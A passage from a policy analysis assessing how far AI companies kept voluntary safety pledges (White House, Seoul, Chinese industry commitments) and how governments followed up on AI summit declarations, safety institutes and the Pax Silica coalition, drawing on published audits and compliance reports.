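Auditors of AI companies' safety pledges have little of the kind of outside intelligence that exists on missiles and hacking, so they mostly have to rely on what the companies publish about themselves. Academics and watchdog groups have still audited the main pledges company by company.

### The White House commitments

The most detailed audit, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored 16 companies on the 2023 White House commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. All made essentially the same eight commitments. They promised to red-team their models (attack them to find dangerous behaviour), share information about risks, and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use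 to run it. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models, research risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change.

The White House did not specify what would count as keeping any of these promises, so Wang and colleagues divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the commitments. For example, they split the promise to reward outsiders into two indicators: whether a company offers bounties or prizes for finding flaws in its AI, and whether its existing bug bounty programme covers AI systems.

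This gave 480 combinations of company and indicator. For each, the researchers considered only evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two of them scored every combination separately and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. If they had scored at random, they would have agreed roughly half the time, because about half of the final scores were positive. The remaining quarter were open to argument, and the whole team settled them by discussion.

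The average score was 53%, or 52% in Wang and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of frontier AI, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September. These two gaps largely overlap because all six Forum members signed in July. The only other July signatory, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average, so signing early doesn't seem to have helped by itself. Wang and colleagues suspected that the July signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. The Forum may also have helped its members by publishing guidance on carrying out voluntary commitments.

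Companies did worst at showing that they protect their model weights. One version of the paper gives the average score as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the text. The difference appears to come from Palantir, which the text lists among eleven companies that scored zero, but which a table scores at 100%. The average is 16.7% if Palantir scored zero and 22.9% if it scored 100%. Either way, most signatories had published nothing that met the standard.

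Some of the high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but many of them received the points even though they made no models that produce either. Those points covered four of the 30 indicators, as many as Apple satisfied in total. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 83.9%. All 16 companies also received a point for reporting what their models can do, which they already have a commercial reason to do.

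Scoring was also inconsistent when a promise didn't apply to a company. Companies without image or audio models got full scores for marking content, but some that largely did not develop models got zero for protecting weights they may not have had. Wang and colleagues recognised this and recommended tailoring future commitments to what each company does.

Differences between companies are more informative for promises that require resources or expose a company to scrutiny. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because both had agreements that let the American safety institute examine their models. Only those two had published evidence of red-teaming for every type of risk named in the commitments. Half of the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

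### Why silence scores zero

Wang and colleagues gave a company a zero if they found no published evidence or if the evidence was inadequate. A company that guarded its model weights carefully but never mentioned it therefore got the same score as one that left them exposed. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company that published nothing might still have kept the other seven.

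Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of security measures could help a thief. Wang and colleagues replied that companies had made these promises in public, partly to earn the public's trust. For each security indicator, at least one company had published enough to meet it, which suggests that the others could say more without helping attackers.

The method can also be too generous. A company could earn a point for a published policy whether or not anyone followed it, and did not lose a point for conduct that conflicted with the commitment. Meta, for instance, received a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. But the researchers did not accept every claim companies made. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme as evidence that it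 had kept its promise, but received no point because it had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems.

The study does not measure the effect of the commitments, because it has no scores for the same companies before they signed or for similar companies that never signed. Its automated searches went back to the start of 2023, about half a year before the first companies signed, so some of the practices that earned points may have predated the commitments.

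Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report months after making a pledge, partly to clarify which of their actions they would not have taken without it. Such reports would help, though a company has a reason to credit its pledge with changes it had already planned. The White House commitments had no equivalent of the emissions reports that researchers used to check the chemical industry's claims.

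### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul pledge required companies to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit began on 10 February 2025. In the text reproduced by AGORA, companies promised to use these frameworks to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples. They also promised to describe what they would do if a model reached a threshold, and a note to the text adds that it should be possible to assess whether that has happened.

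These promises apply only to frontier models, so a company without one could argue that it had nothing to assess. But all sixteen companies had agreed to publish a framework, and the text made no separate exception for those with less advanced models.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories shortly after the deadline. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The United Nations' telecommunications agency, the ITU, summarised the results in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025): six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them, and six had fallen short. "Fully met" is a generous description, since no company scored above a B- and The Midas Project considered the thresholds vague even at companies that had published frameworks, such as OpenAI and Microsoft.

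Four more companies joined the pledge days before the Paris summit, bringing the total to twenty: Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The breakdown below comes from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which also lists the companies that had not published a framework.

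| Country | Published a framework | Published something narrower | Published neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM | Inflection |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung | None |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | None | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | None | None |
| France | None | None | Mistral |
| China | None | None | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |

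IBM had summarised its existing rules for governing AI, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Six of the sixteen original signatories still lacked a full framework, the same number as in February 2025. More recent evidence shows little change. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used information up to 3 June 2026, still listed Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) as not having published a full framework.

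Twelve of the twenty signatories published a policy, but that figure overstates what the pledge achieved. According to METR, companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. Anthropic published its first that month, so the commitment to publish required nothing new of it.

Companies that published their frameworks later provide better evidence that the commitments had an effect. Meta published its framework only days before the deadline, and Nvidia published one after joining the commitments. An earlier version of METR's list included Nvidia among the signatories without a framework. Accepting a public deadline probably influenced when both companies published, though they might have published something eventually without one.

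The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. It is hard to tell how much of this later improvement came from the companies' voluntary commitments and how much from preparing to obey the law.

### Capacity, cost or interest

Nine of the eleven American signatories have published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries. Differences in technical capacity do not explain the individual cases well. The Future of Life Institute includes Mistral and Z.ai among the nine leading companies it grades, but neither has published a framework. Cohere, Naver and G42 have all published one, although they are not among those nine.

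Company size doesn't explain much about who published a framework either. Magic and Cohere published full frameworks, while IBM and Samsung, which are much larger, did not. A large company may be able to afford more evaluators and lawyers, but it also has more products that a strict framework could delay.

The cost of writing a framework is an even weaker explanation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that any developer can copy for free. Companies can also get outside help. The founder of SaferAI, a French risk-management organisation, said it had co-written G42's framework (Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*). The template came out after the Seoul deadline, so it doesn't show that missing the deadline was inexcusable. But a company that still had no framework in 2026 could not easily blame the cost of drafting one.

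Following a framework costs more than writing one. A company that commits to specific thresholds may have to run expensive tests, tighten security or hold back a profitable model. It may also face legal penalties. A California law, for example, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that expects little benefit from publishing a framework may prefer to avoid these risks.

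That makes interest the most plausible explanation for many of the gaps, though companies' interests may differ. IBM and Inflection may have believed that they had no frontier model and so had little to promise. The Future of Life Institute judged that Mistral's leadership "consistently downplays" frontier risks. Chinese companies could sign a domestic pledge that did not commit them to setting thresholds.

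Mistral's case also shows why a company without a published framework may still have one. Mistral signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers of the riskiest models must give the EU's AI Office a framework. It might therefore have given regulators a framework that it has not made public. If so, it had the capacity to write a framework but chose not to publish it, though it had promised at Seoul that it would.

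The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. Interest is hard to observe and can be made to fit almost any outcome, and the audits do not include explanations from every company that failed to publish. With only twenty signatories, eleven of them American, we also cannot separate the effect of a company's nationality from the effects of its market, government and investors.

### What the published frameworks require

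METR's list of publishers includes a company whether its framework is strict or almost empty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined what the twelve published frameworks commit companies to do, using 65 weighted criteria based largely on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, decides which are acceptable, reduces them, and assigns responsibility for these tasks.

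Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that low scores may be natural in a new field, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. They therefore also calculated what a company would score if, on every criterion, it adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks. This "peer ceiling" was 54%.

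The ceiling can be much higher than any company's score because companies do well on different criteria. If there were two equally important criteria, and one company fully met only the first while another fully met only the second, each would score 50%, but a company that copied both would score 100%. The actual ceiling is 54%, three times the median, so companies could commit to much more without inventing anything new.

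The gap was largest for governance, where the ceiling was 75% and the median 20%. For analysing and evaluating risk, the ceiling was 39% and the median 17%. The median score for having a senior risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors. A company may not know how to measure the chance that a future model escapes human control, but lack of scientific knowledge can't explain these omissions, because other industries have long known how to appoint a senior risk officer and have internal auditors check decisions.

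The frameworks were also weak on thresholds. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. At Seoul, signatories had agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Companies that published on time may therefore still have left out part of what they had promised to include.

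Companies keep discretion over many of the most important decisions. Most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for steps such as pausing development, and do not make clear who can make or veto the decision. Several companies measure risk relative to what their competitors have released, so standards could fall across the industry if each company waits for another to be more careful. Stelling and colleagues thought this flexibility might be sensible given how much is unknown, but it gives outsiders little basis for saying that a company has broken its commitments.

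The same study found that some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without clear justification, even though the Seoul signatories had promised to explain changes publicly. Frameworks also change quickly, so scores go out of date. According to METR's *Published company policies*, Anthropic has issued five new versions of its policy since February 2026, so its 34% score applies to a version it has since replaced.

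These scores measure only written commitments, so a company with a vague framework might act more carefully than one with a detailed framework that its managers ignore. The researchers also worked at SaferAI, which had helped write one of the twelve frameworks they graded. But they published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check their judgements for bias.

### The Chinese industry commitments

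Only one Chinese company signed at Seoul in May 2024, but seventeen signed a separate set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments that December. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among them. The signatories promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent, and do safety research.

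DeepSeek also signed the Chinese commitments, a month before its latest model attracted worldwide attention. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that much of the Chinese text resembled the Seoul commitments and some of the wording was identical. The Chinese commitments went further on data security and open-source models, but they did not focus on the central part of the Seoul pledge, which was to set red lines and decide in advance what to do if a model crossed one. Singer suggested that Beijing, eager to show support for its AI industry, might have seen red lines as too restrictive.

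The transparency promise was also easier to keep. In the version of the text that NetEase reposted, companies agree to disclose what their models can do, where they are suitable and what their limits are. They can tell the public about potential risks through model documentation or service agreements. Most companies that sell an AI product already publish something like this, so the commitment may have changed little.

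On the other hand, Chinese companies may have felt more pressure to comply than they would with a purely voluntary commitment. The think tank that announced the commitments belongs to China's industry ministry, and an industry alliance guided by the same ministry led the effort. According to Singer, the alliance's recommendations and a pledge from 2019 and 2020 helped form the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that expects a promise to become law has reason to prepare early, so any change in its conduct would be hard to attribute to the promise alone.

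Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to a safety institute, at the Paris summit in February 2025. That July, at a major AI conference in China, the December commitments reappeared under the association's name, with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and frontier risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. Its absence may mean little, because on another account the new text was a plan for future work that companies had not yet had any reason to sign, and DeepSeek and others had already described how they were carrying out the original commitments. Those descriptions came from the companies themselves, so they are better evidence of disclosure than of safe conduct.

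The Seoul pledge seems to have had even less influence on Chinese companies' publications. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled it. By June 2026, Z.ai, a signatory, had published no safety framework, and neither had the non-signatories Alibaba and DeepSeek. This comparison gives no sign that signing had an effect, though three companies are too few to rule one out. The closest Chinese equivalent to a safety framework came from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory that had not signed. It published results from its own evaluations and a strategy for reducing risks.

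A company can become more cautious without publishing a framework. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model. A staged release can give a developer time to find problems before everyone has access, but it can also serve commercial purposes. Without a framework, outsiders have no published rule to judge the decision by.

### Newer grades and the G7 questionnaire

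The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, published the newest broad audit in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. They relied on public evidence and questionnaire answers from five of the companies.

The index also records which companies filed reports under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Since February 2025, this process has invited developers to voluntarily answer detailed questions about safety and governance in seven areas. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes the answers in full. The published answers make companies easier to compare, but companies are still describing their own conduct.

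| Company | Seoul pledge | Public safety framework | G7 report | EU code of practice | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Yes | Filed | Signed | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed | Yes | Filed | Signed | C |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Yes | Filed | Signed | C |
| Meta | Signed | Yes | None | Declined | D+ |
| Z.ai | Signed | No | None; based outside the G7 | No public position | D- |
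| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | No | None; based outside the G7 | No public position | D- |
| xAI | Signed | Yes | None | Signed the safety and security chapter | F |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | No | None; based outside the G7 | No public position | F |
| Mistral | Signed | No | None | Signed | F |

The seven Seoul signatories averaged about 1.4 on the American grading scale, where an A is worth 4, while the two non-signatories averaged about 0.7. Part of this difference may be built into the grades, because signing the Seoul commitments is one of the index's indicators. Two signatories, xAI and Mistral, also scored below Alibaba, which had not signed, so a signature is a poor guide to how these experts judged a particular company.

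The grades have not generally improved as companies have signed more pledges and published more documents. Among the eight companies also graded in the winter 2025 edition, one grade rose (Meta's), four fell and three stayed the same. Some of this could reflect changes in the audit, which added two indicators and one expert. Each expert also chose how to weight the indicators, so a small change in a grade may not mean that conduct changed.

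Another weakness of the index as a measure of conduct is that some indicators concern a company's opinions. One is whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company could reject that proposal and still test its models carefully. The Future of Life Institute also acknowledged that it could not independently verify companies' claims and had to assume their official reports were true.

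This is a particular problem for claims about implementation. Anthropic and Meta reported that most of the policies and safeguards in their frameworks were in operation, and the index lists implementation at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. Nobody outside the companies appears to have checked these descriptions in a comparable way. A company that promised little might also call its framework "substantially implemented" while one with more ambitious plans still has work to do.

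The record of G7 reports again suggests selection, since the companies that took this new opportunity to report voluntarily were those that already disclosed the most. Six of the nine companies are based in G7 countries, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed. These three also had the highest scores in the audit by Wang and colleagues, which covered disclosures up to the end of 2024. Lack of capacity again seems an unlikely explanation for not filing, because Meta had the money and staff to answer a questionnaire and did not.

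Voluntary disclosure can also stop. xAI had answered earlier editions of the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire but did not return the 2026 one. OpenAI returned it and disclosed that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. At Seoul, OpenAI had promised that if information was too sensitive to publish, it would share it with trusted bodies such as governments, "as appropriate".

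## What governments did after signing declarations on frontier AI

The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars, students and professionals based at the University of Toronto, has checked every year since 1996 whether governments kept the promises they made at G7 summits. A sister group does the same for the G20, whose members include China, India and Russia. Both groups have graded promises about AI, and their reports are the closest thing to a systematic score of what governments did afterwards.

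### High scores for easy promises

The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) uses public sources to score what each member did about a selection of the summit's promises over roughly the next year. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise. The average is then converted to a percentage, with +1 as 100%, 0 as 50% and −1 as 0%. If six of the eight G7 members (seven countries and the European Union) comply fully and two comply partly, the average is +0.75, or 88%. The percentages can make compliance sound better than it was, since a summit where every member did only part of what it promised would still score 50%.

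In September 2023, G20 leaders meeting in New Delhi promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave all 20 members the highest score for compliance with this promise.

The grading rules made a lower score hard to get. A member could get credit for promoting cooperation without starting anything new, and even a verbal affirmation could count. Work on governance also counted as cooperation, so a single action could satisfy both halves of the commitment.

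Argentina's entry shows how little the credited actions had to do with the promise. The first action that Raina and Batra list is a seminar on web accessibility and AI, which Argentina organised with a regional telecommunications body on 20 September 2023. The grading period had begun nine days earlier, and the seminar was the third in a series, so the organisers had almost certainly planned it before the summit. Raina and Batra also list a resolution on AI that the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus in March 2024. Every G20 country could have claimed credit for it, because adoption required only that no country object.

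A score that is the same for everyone also can't show whether technical capacity matters. The United States and Indonesia both got +1, but that doesn't mean they did similar things or found the promise equally easy to keep.

The G7 rules can be stricter. In 2024 the leaders promised to work to ensure that AI fosters inclusion and equal opportunities at work. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) required at least four "strong" actions for full marks, such as paying for research or retraining workers. Attending a meeting or voicing support counted only as a weak action. Every member except France got full marks. But the rule counts actions regardless of their size, so a government with dozens of programmes will reach four more easily than a small government would.

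| Summit | Promise | Members with full marks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20, 2023 | Promote cooperation and discussion on AI governance | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| G7, 2024 | Make AI foster inclusion and equal opportunities at work | 7 of 8 | 94% |
| G7, 2025 | Keep investing in AI adoption by small and medium-sized companies | 6 of 8 | 88% |
| G7, 2025 | Adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems | 6 of 8 | 88% |
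| G7, 2025 | Develop a roadmap for standards-based critical minerals markets | 0 of 8 | 31% |

None of these promises concerns the safety of frontier models. The two AI promises from 2025 are about using more AI, which most governments wanted to do anyway. The table includes the minerals promise for comparison because it required the members to produce a particular document together. It scored lowest of the 20 promises the group graded that year, while a promise to take "actions that support biological diversity" scored 100%. One case can't establish a rule, but this one fits the argument of Downs and colleagues that high compliance often reflects shallow promises.

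Compliance scores also depend on when the assessment is made. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) reports 75% compliance with the promise on smaller companies in December 2025. By June 2026, France's and Germany's scores had risen from partial to full compliance, perhaps because the two governments acted late or because the researchers found more evidence.

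John Kirton, who directs the G7 Research Group, is more optimistic about what the compliance grades mean. In *G7 AI Governance* (2025), he reports average compliance of 92% with the G7's AI promises, compared with 78% for its promises on all subjects, and concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits.

That average covers only four of the more than 100 promises on AI and quantum technology that he counts since 2018. One of the four, a 2019 promise to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", scored 100%. The advantage also disappears in a larger sample. In *G7 France*, Scott combined the promises on AI, digital technology and quantum technology and found average compliance of 74% across 22 of them.

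The G7's AI promises have also shifted away from risk. Kirton classed 21 of the 24 AI promises from the 2018 summit as dealing with risks. The leaders' 2025 statement on AI contained 47 promises, and only eight mentioned any risk. A government could therefore keep a high compliance score while promising less about safety.

Leaders notice the grades. After the 2015 summit, the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, cited the Toronto figures and said Germany's 87% came off "pretty well". A low grade might embarrass a government into acting, but only if graders are willing to give low grades.

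### Institutes planned before the declaration

Safety institutes are a better test because founding one takes money and staff, and governments usually announce the decision. If the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 led governments to found these institutes, the decisions should have come after it.

Britain and the United States decided to create the two most important AI safety institutes before they signed the Bletchley Declaration, so signing cannot have caused either decision. Britain announced a taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023, with £100 million in initial funding. On 26 October, days before the summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that Britain would set up a safety institute, and the taskforce became that institute. The United States announced its own on 1 November, the day the summit opened.

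The summit may still have led governments to act sooner, because both a host and its guests want something to announce. Simmons and Hopkins thought treaties could have this kind of early effect. But the pressure would have come from holding a summit, and governments might have felt it even if the meeting had ended without a declaration.

The declarations are more likely to have influenced the later institutes, though each case has a complication. Japan announced its institute the month after Bletchley. Canada set aside C$50 million for one in April 2024, a month before leaders at Seoul promised to create or expand such bodies. Singapore gave the role to a research centre it had founded in 2022. Australia signed both declarations but did not announce an institute until November 2025, so signing alone evidently did not make an institute a priority. These governments may have felt bound by the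 declarations, or they may have copied Britain and the United States, as they might have done without any declaration.

A government can also found an institute without giving it the money or legal power to do much. Congress gave the American institute about $10 million for 2024, a small sum for the country with most of the leading developers. Neither the British nor the American institute started with the legal power to make companies hand over models.

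Developers were slow to give government institutes access to their models, but access later improved. By the end of 2024, the British and American institutes had jointly tested one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI before release. This is the clearest change in conduct that followed Bletchley. It involved the two states with the most technical capacity, and the companies had a reason to take part because government institutes can offer free testing by specialists, some of whom may know classified facts about weapons. The companies might have accepted this testing without a summit, but the institutes might not have existed without one.

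In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names reflect changed political priorities, since "safety" had fallen out of favour in Washington, but both institutes survived. That suggests the governments by then wanted them for their own reasons, whatever part the declarations had played at first.

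Governments now also use the institutes in diplomacy. When leaders met online in November 2026 for the Paris call on AI safety, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the British institute's expertise, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's Sanae Takaichi cited the Japanese institute's expertise and stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which leaves each government free to decide how closely to monitor them.

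### What the network offered weaker members

At Seoul, governments also agreed to form a network of their institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Commission as members. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that also omits the word "safety".

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has probably helped states with little technical capacity most through joint testing, in which several institutes run the same tests on a model and compare results. Kenya is a member, although no Kenyan company builds frontier models. One exercise covered ten languages, including Swahili. Developers test most thoroughly in English, so a model's safeguards may work less well in other languages, and Kenya would struggle to investigate that on its own.

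States outside the network gained less, but they can use the British institute's free testing software and read the public international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. Governments backed that report at Bletchley, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has led it. A ministry with two technical staff can use the software and the report to learn what to ask a developer.

Kenya still cannot make the developer answer, because a report and a piece of software do not give it a right to examine an unreleased American model. The tests it can join mostly concern models that are already public. In September 2026, Kenya's president was among the leaders who called for countries in all regions to have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation", according to the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland. His call suggests that the earlier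 declarations had not delivered this access.

The network makes it easier for its weaker members to keep pledges to test or understand models (a lower c in the earlier model), but not pledges to hold back a dangerous model.

### The thresholds ministers aimed for

The ministers who met at Seoul in May 2024 promised to work towards shared thresholds for severe risks, a more specific commitment than the leaders had made. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

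The Paris summit's statement contained no such thresholds, and later texts suggest that governments have still not agreed on any. The leaders who signed the September 2026 call wanted UN members to explore an institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", but they did not specify the thresholds, as the Hindustan Times pointed out. An international appeal called *red lines* asks governments to agree on clear and verifiable limits by the end of 2026 and to hold all advanced developers to shared thresholds, so its organisers evidently don't think the Seoul ministers have already done this.

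This evidence is indirect. Safety institutes may have agreed on technical criteria without publishing them, and an unpublished threshold could still influence how they test. But it could not give developers in different countries the common standard the ministers wanted.

Lack of knowledge partly explains why governments did not agree on thresholds. Nobody yet knows exactly how capable a model must be before it makes a biological attack much more likely, and the states with the most technical capacity are hardly better placed to settle that than those with the least. But this can't be the whole explanation, because several companies had published their own thresholds by the Paris summit. Although those thresholds were often vague, ministers could have adopted a provisional version and revised it later.

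Governments also had reasons not to pursue a shared threshold. It would limit American companies most, and the US administration that took office in January 2025 was much less interested in limiting them. The EU was writing binding rules and may have preferred to put its effort there. Because the ministers had promised only to work towards thresholds, a government could attend a few meetings, lose interest, and still say it had kept its promise.

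Without a common threshold, companies decide for themselves which risks are intolerable. Low-capacity states lack the staff to judge whether a company's threshold is sensible, so even a crude common threshold would serve them better.

### Who signed as the subject changed

Kirton reports that the EU, the African Union and 62 countries accepted the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain rejected it. Those two countries had founded the first safety institutes. China, which had stayed out of the Seoul declaration, accepted the Paris statement.

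Britain declined to sign, objecting partly that the text did not deal adequately with national security. It kept its institute, however, and soon renamed it the AI Security Institute. Most of the countries that did sign had no frontier developers and no institute, so signing required little of them. The signatures therefore don't show that capable states gave up on safety while others took it up, and counting them would hold Britain's refusal against it while ignoring its institute's testing.

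The American and British refusal also applied only to that text, and both governments were still willing to make AI pledges whose contents they liked. Four months later, at the G7 summit in Canada, their leaders agreed to the long list of AI promises described above, most of which concerned economic benefits.

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 focused more on the concerns of countries that use AI without building it. It was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South, according to *Building Momentum* by Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that includes companies and civil society groups. The coalition said the resulting Delhi Declaration emphasised transparency, data on how people use AI, and models that work in more languages.

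These aims suit low-capacity states better than a promise to restrain models they don't have. With better data on everyday use, a government could see where AI is causing problems in its schools or clinics, and collecting that data takes less expertise than testing a model for dangerous capabilities. But most of the data belongs to the companies, and most of these are foreign. Partnership on AI raised a related problem when it asked which countries have the infrastructure to take part as "genuine partners rather than passive recipients".

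The organisation also promised to track what governments had agreed at all four summits and how far they had carried it out. Such a record would be valuable, because more than two years after Bletchley the governments themselves had not produced one that outsiders could easily use.

In September 2026, Finland and Norway launched a call that returned to frontier safety, this time without the United States, China, Britain or France. Its supporters at launch included Germany and Canada as well as Kenya and Moldova.

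The signatories asked companies to accept outside testing and UN members to consider a new institution. They also asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and spread scientific capacity more widely. The text includes no budget or date for any of this.

Moldova could meet its commitments by reporting incidents and supporting the proposal at the UN, but it cannot make an American company accept an outside evaluator. Germany and the European Commission have more leverage because companies want to sell in Europe. The call may therefore matter most if it helps the EU defend or extend existing binding rules, in which case the resulting change in conduct would come as much from the law as from the pledge.

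The call may also influence states that did not sign. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported that, on the day of the launch, the UN secretary-general endorsed the idea of a new institution. He paired his endorsement with a briefing on loss of human control from the UN's scientific panel on AI. Such support can put a proposal on the agenda, but the United States and China can still ignore it. The signatories turned to the next round of pledges only weeks after the call, too soon to judge whether any of them had begun sharing incident reports.

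### A pledge with benefits for members

The United States took a different approach and in December 2025 launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the minerals, chips, energy and transport that AI depends on. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes the coalition's aim as bringing trusted partners together to compete with China over these supply chains. India joined in New Delhi in February 2026 (Lokmat Times, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*), the same month the city hosted the AI summit.

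*US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the coalition had grown from a handful of members to 21, including the EU, in several months. The members included Finland and Norway, which launched their call for control of frontier models three months later, and six other countries that would support that call. These eight governments both asked for stricter oversight of AI and sought a better place in the American supply chain.

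Ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Anews relayed a report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within a week.

In principle, a pledge of this kind should change conduct more than a summit declaration does. Safer models benefit everyone, including states that promised nothing, so a government can leave the effort to others. But members of a club can keep access to scarce chips for themselves. A government that might lose this access has a reason to keep its word even if it cares little about its reputation. In the earlier notation, r, the loss from being caught in a breach, would be large.

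In the declaration, as reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but none of them promises to sell chips. Most of the declaration defines what the members want to protect: technologies whose theft could give an adversary a military or economic advantage, and infrastructure such as ports and data networks. The signatories agree to protect these together and to set up working groups. Five proposed groups would cover policy, the use of AI in important sectors, supply chains, secure supply-chain hubs, and security.

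The declaration also has no procedure for deciding that a member has fallen short, or for withholding benefits if it has. Members mention cooperating to enforce their "respective policies", which a government could satisfy with the export controls it already has. Members may still face a real threat of losing access, since the United States can restrict chip exports. But it could do that before the declaration too, so a country that tightens its controls to please the United States may be responding to American power more than to the declaration.

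Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* suggested that the true test would be whether partners get better access to chips, critical minerals and energy infrastructure. That would show whether the benefits arrived. Showing that those benefits changed conduct would also require evidence of what members did in return, such as blocking a sale they would otherwise have allowed.

Some funding may follow the agreement. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, though it is unclear who would pay for and monitor them. The outlet is little known, so the figures need confirmation. If the cargo project goes ahead, it would at least produce something outsiders can see.

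These ten signatories also have unequal capacity, but the inequality has a different effect than it does for safety pledges. Qatar does not need to test a frontier model to protect a port or supply energy, and Australia has minerals that the United States wants. A state with no AI developers can therefore offer or withhold something of value, which gives it more bargaining power than it had at Bletchley.

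The G7's record suggests that the shared interest may not be enough. In 2025, the United States, Japan and Britain joined a G7 promise to develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets, and each stood to gain from a more secure supply. A year later, van Nieuwstadt and Goheen gave the United States and Britain partial marks for keeping the promise and gave Japan the lowest mark on the scale.

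## What governments did after pledges on military AI

Governments have made separate pledges about how their armed forces use AI. These should be easier to keep than the civil ones in one respect, because a government commands its own forces and doesn't need a foreign developer's cooperation. But they are much harder to check, because armed forces keep most of what their systems do secret.
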